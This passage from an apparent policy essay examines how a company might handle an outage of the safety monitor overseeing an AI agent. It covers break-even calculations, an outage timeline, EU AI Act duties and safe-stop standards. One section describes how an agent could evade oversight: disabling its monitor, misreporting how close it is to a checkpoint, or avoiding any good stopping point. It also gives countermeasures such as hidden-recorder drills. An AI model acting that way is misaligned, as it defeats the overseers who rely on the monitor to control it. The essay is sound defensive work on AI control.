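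The reactor break-even formula, t = q/λ, gives the longest worthwhile wait for a checkpoint, where q is the expected harm from an abrupt stop and λ is the expected harm from each further hour of work. That wait is 0.05/0.04, or 1.25 hours, without an engineer and five hours with one. If the agent has only an even chance of reaching the checkpoint in time, the five-hour limit falls to two and a half hours. The 60-minute cap in clause 4 is shorter than all three limits.

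These figures assume that the monitor's failure was unrelated to the agent. Suppose instead that the agent may have disabled the monitor to do something harmful in the next 20 minutes, and that the engineer would catch only half of such attempts because the agent would disguise them. Each percentage point of suspicion then adds 0.01 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.1 units to the expected loss from letting it finish. Stopping at once becomes the better choice when suspicion reaches about 0.5%, or 1 in 220. The officer therefore needs good evidence about what caused the failure, not just a general impression that the agent is well behaved.

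| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The monitoring service stops sending its signal. |
| 14:01 | The service declares the monitor inoperable and pauses the agent between commands. The lock stays on. |
| 14:07 | The engineer on call confirms by telephone that a power failure has hit the data centre that runs the monitor. The agent has no access to that building's systems. |
| 14:10 | The safety officer approves the remaining commands in the batch, and the agent resumes under the engineer's eye. |
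| 14:30 | The batch ends. The engineer counts the orders in both tables and moves the agent to Mode 1. |
| 16:00 | The monitor returns and catches all the planted commands. |
| 16:40 | A reviewer has read the 20 minutes of transcript. The officer lets the agent return to Mode 3. |

If the engineer had not found the cause by 14:16, the service would have stopped the agent, and an engineer who knew the database could have finished the batch by hand. That would have avoided the danger from the agent, but people make mistakes in unfamiliar work, and the shop would have stayed closed longer.

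The engineer may catch fewer than the assumed three in four harmful commands. Carlucci and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to read an agent's explanation of its work before the work itself, and then look for what the explanation has led them to expect. The engineer should therefore see each command before the agent's reason for it. Bye asks whether people who spend years only monitoring and reviewing will still be able to step in. The company could have its engineers carry out a few batches themselves each month.

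### What the EU's AI Act requires

The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act. Its detailed safety duties, which did not yet apply in late 2026, cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The shop's migration agent would probably fall outside that class.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. If a stop button halted the migration with half the orders deleted, it would be hard to call that state safe. Named checkpoints are one way to meet the requirement.

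Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as measures a provider may use, but does not require them or specify what they should contain.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, also have a duty under Article 26. Perez notes that they must suspend a high-risk system when they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. It is unclear whether a monitoring outage is such a reason. A deployer could argue that an outage is not evidence of how the system is behaving. A regulator could answer that if a system was acceptable only because it was monitored, it presents a risk as soon as the monitoring stops.

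None of the three articles deals directly with a missing monitor. Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume, but the Act is more detailed than most of its counterparts. Perez examined 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified when a system may start again. A company could comply with all of these instruments and still need a rule like the one above.

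### An agent that behaves differently when unwatched

Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, an AI agent that can tell its monitor is down may do things it would otherwise avoid. Clause 4 would then give the agent more freedom at a time when it should have less.

The rule can reduce this danger by preventing an agent from causing its own exemption. An agent might try to do so in at least three ways. It could disable the monitor, which is why clause 4 requires evidence about the cause. It could claim to be at a delicate point in its work, so the engineer should check the database, rather than ask the agent, to find out how far away the checkpoint is. Or it could arrange its work so that there is never a good moment to stop. The company can prevent that by approving the checkpoints before the task starts and refusing any plan that puts them more than an hour apart.

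*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a general design that would help, though it reports no test results. The design separates the part of a system that decides what agents may do from the part that carries out the work, and an agent that delegates a task cannot pass on more authority than it has. The illustrative rule applies this separation by keeping the monitor's status signal, the mode controls and the list of checkpoints on machines that the agents cannot reach.

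The officer should not rely on the agent's assessment of itself either. The Shanghai monograph points out that a system's check of its own plan offers little protection if it uses the same faulty picture of the world that produced the plan. The monograph recommends independent measurements.

It would also help if the agent could not tell when the monitor was down, so the service should not announce outages to it. Engineers could approve commands one by one at random times when the monitor is working, so that a request for approval does not reveal an outage. The company could also run drills in a sandbox, switching the monitor off while a hidden recorder runs. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of unwatched sessions, 300 drills would have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, provided the agent did not recognise them as drills.

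That proviso may not hold for a very capable agent, in which case the objection succeeds. If a company has good reason to think an agent would exploit a gap in monitoring, it should delete clause 4 for that agent and accept that a database will occasionally be damaged. The company should not use that agent for tasks in which an abrupt stop could hurt someone.

### No agreed safe state

The rule depends on having a safe place to stop, and for many tasks nobody has agreed what that is. Robotics has the same difficulty. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that no response is safe for every robot, since a robot that is balancing or supporting a person may do harm by stopping.

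Engineers do not use one stopping rule for every machine. An international standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, generally allows an emergency stop either to cut the power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled halt first, depending on the risk. The survey *Physical AI* notes an exception for machines where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard, as long as something monitors that they stay still. That exception may not be available when a monitor is down.

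*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that, at the moment of stopping, estimates whether a walking robot can still come to a stable stand, and switches to a policy for falling if it can't. In simulation, it stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting positions. A failure rate of about 1 in 28 is high for an emergency stop, but the controller does at least check whether stopping may fail.

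The problem is easier for software agents because they don't fall over while an engineer decides what to do. A company can usually define a safe state for each task, just as nuclear specifications require hot shutdown for one fault and cold shutdown for another. For the migration, the safe state is the end of a batch, and for an agent that sends customers' refunds, it might be the point when every refund is either paid or cancelled. If nobody can identify a safe state for a task, that is a reason to keep the agent in Mode 2.

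### Unknown failure rates

All the numbers in the migration example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found by likelihood or severity, because the necessary data are not public and they thought estimates made without that data would look more reliable than they were.

Testing cannot easily supply the missing figures. Bye notes that developers may be content with an AI system that is right 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous command in a million, a company would need to run about three million tests without a miss. The tests would also have to resemble the real commands, and nobody can guarantee that they would.

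Only clause 4 of the rule depends on these rates. The bar on upward changes, the permission to stop and the conditions for return would be the same whether agents went wrong once in 50 hours or once in 50,000. Clause 4 compares finishing the batch with stopping at once, and finishing remains better until the agent is about 15 times as dangerous as assumed.

The comparison is far more sensitive to the cause of the outage than to how often agents misbehave, since a half-percent suspicion about the cause reverses it. An officer with ten minutes should therefore use them to find out why the monitor failed rather than to refine an estimate of the misbehavior rate.

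A company can also start collecting the figures it lacks. It should record how long each outage lasted, what caused it, what the agents were doing and whether the review found anything wrong. After a year or two, these records would give a usable failure rate for the monitor, but probably not a usable rate of harmful commands, which should be too rare to estimate.

### Exceptions that become habits

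An officer who has used clause 4 ten times without trouble will probably approve the eleventh use more quickly. The NRC heard the same concern about route (b) in 2003.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at an AI company. Permission exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of work to review grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control, so safeguards meant to back one another up decline together.

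The simplest defence is to count exceptions. The paper suggests that companies report the number and age of their permission and sandbox exceptions, giving full details to an independent auditor in confidence and summaries to the public. Under the illustrative rule, the count would include every use of clause 4, every outage whose cause was still unknown when it ended and every checkpoint that an agent failed to reach in time.

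A fixed quota, say three uses of clause 4 in a quarter, would be simpler, but on the fourth occasion the officer would have to stop an agent abruptly even if that was more dangerous, for example because it could damage a database. The officer might also be tempted not to declare the monitor inoperable. It would be better to allow clause 4 whenever it is justified and restrict new work instead. After the third use in a quarter, no agent could begin a new task in Mode 3 until senior managers had examined why the monitor kept failing. The company would then lose output until it dealt with the monitor.
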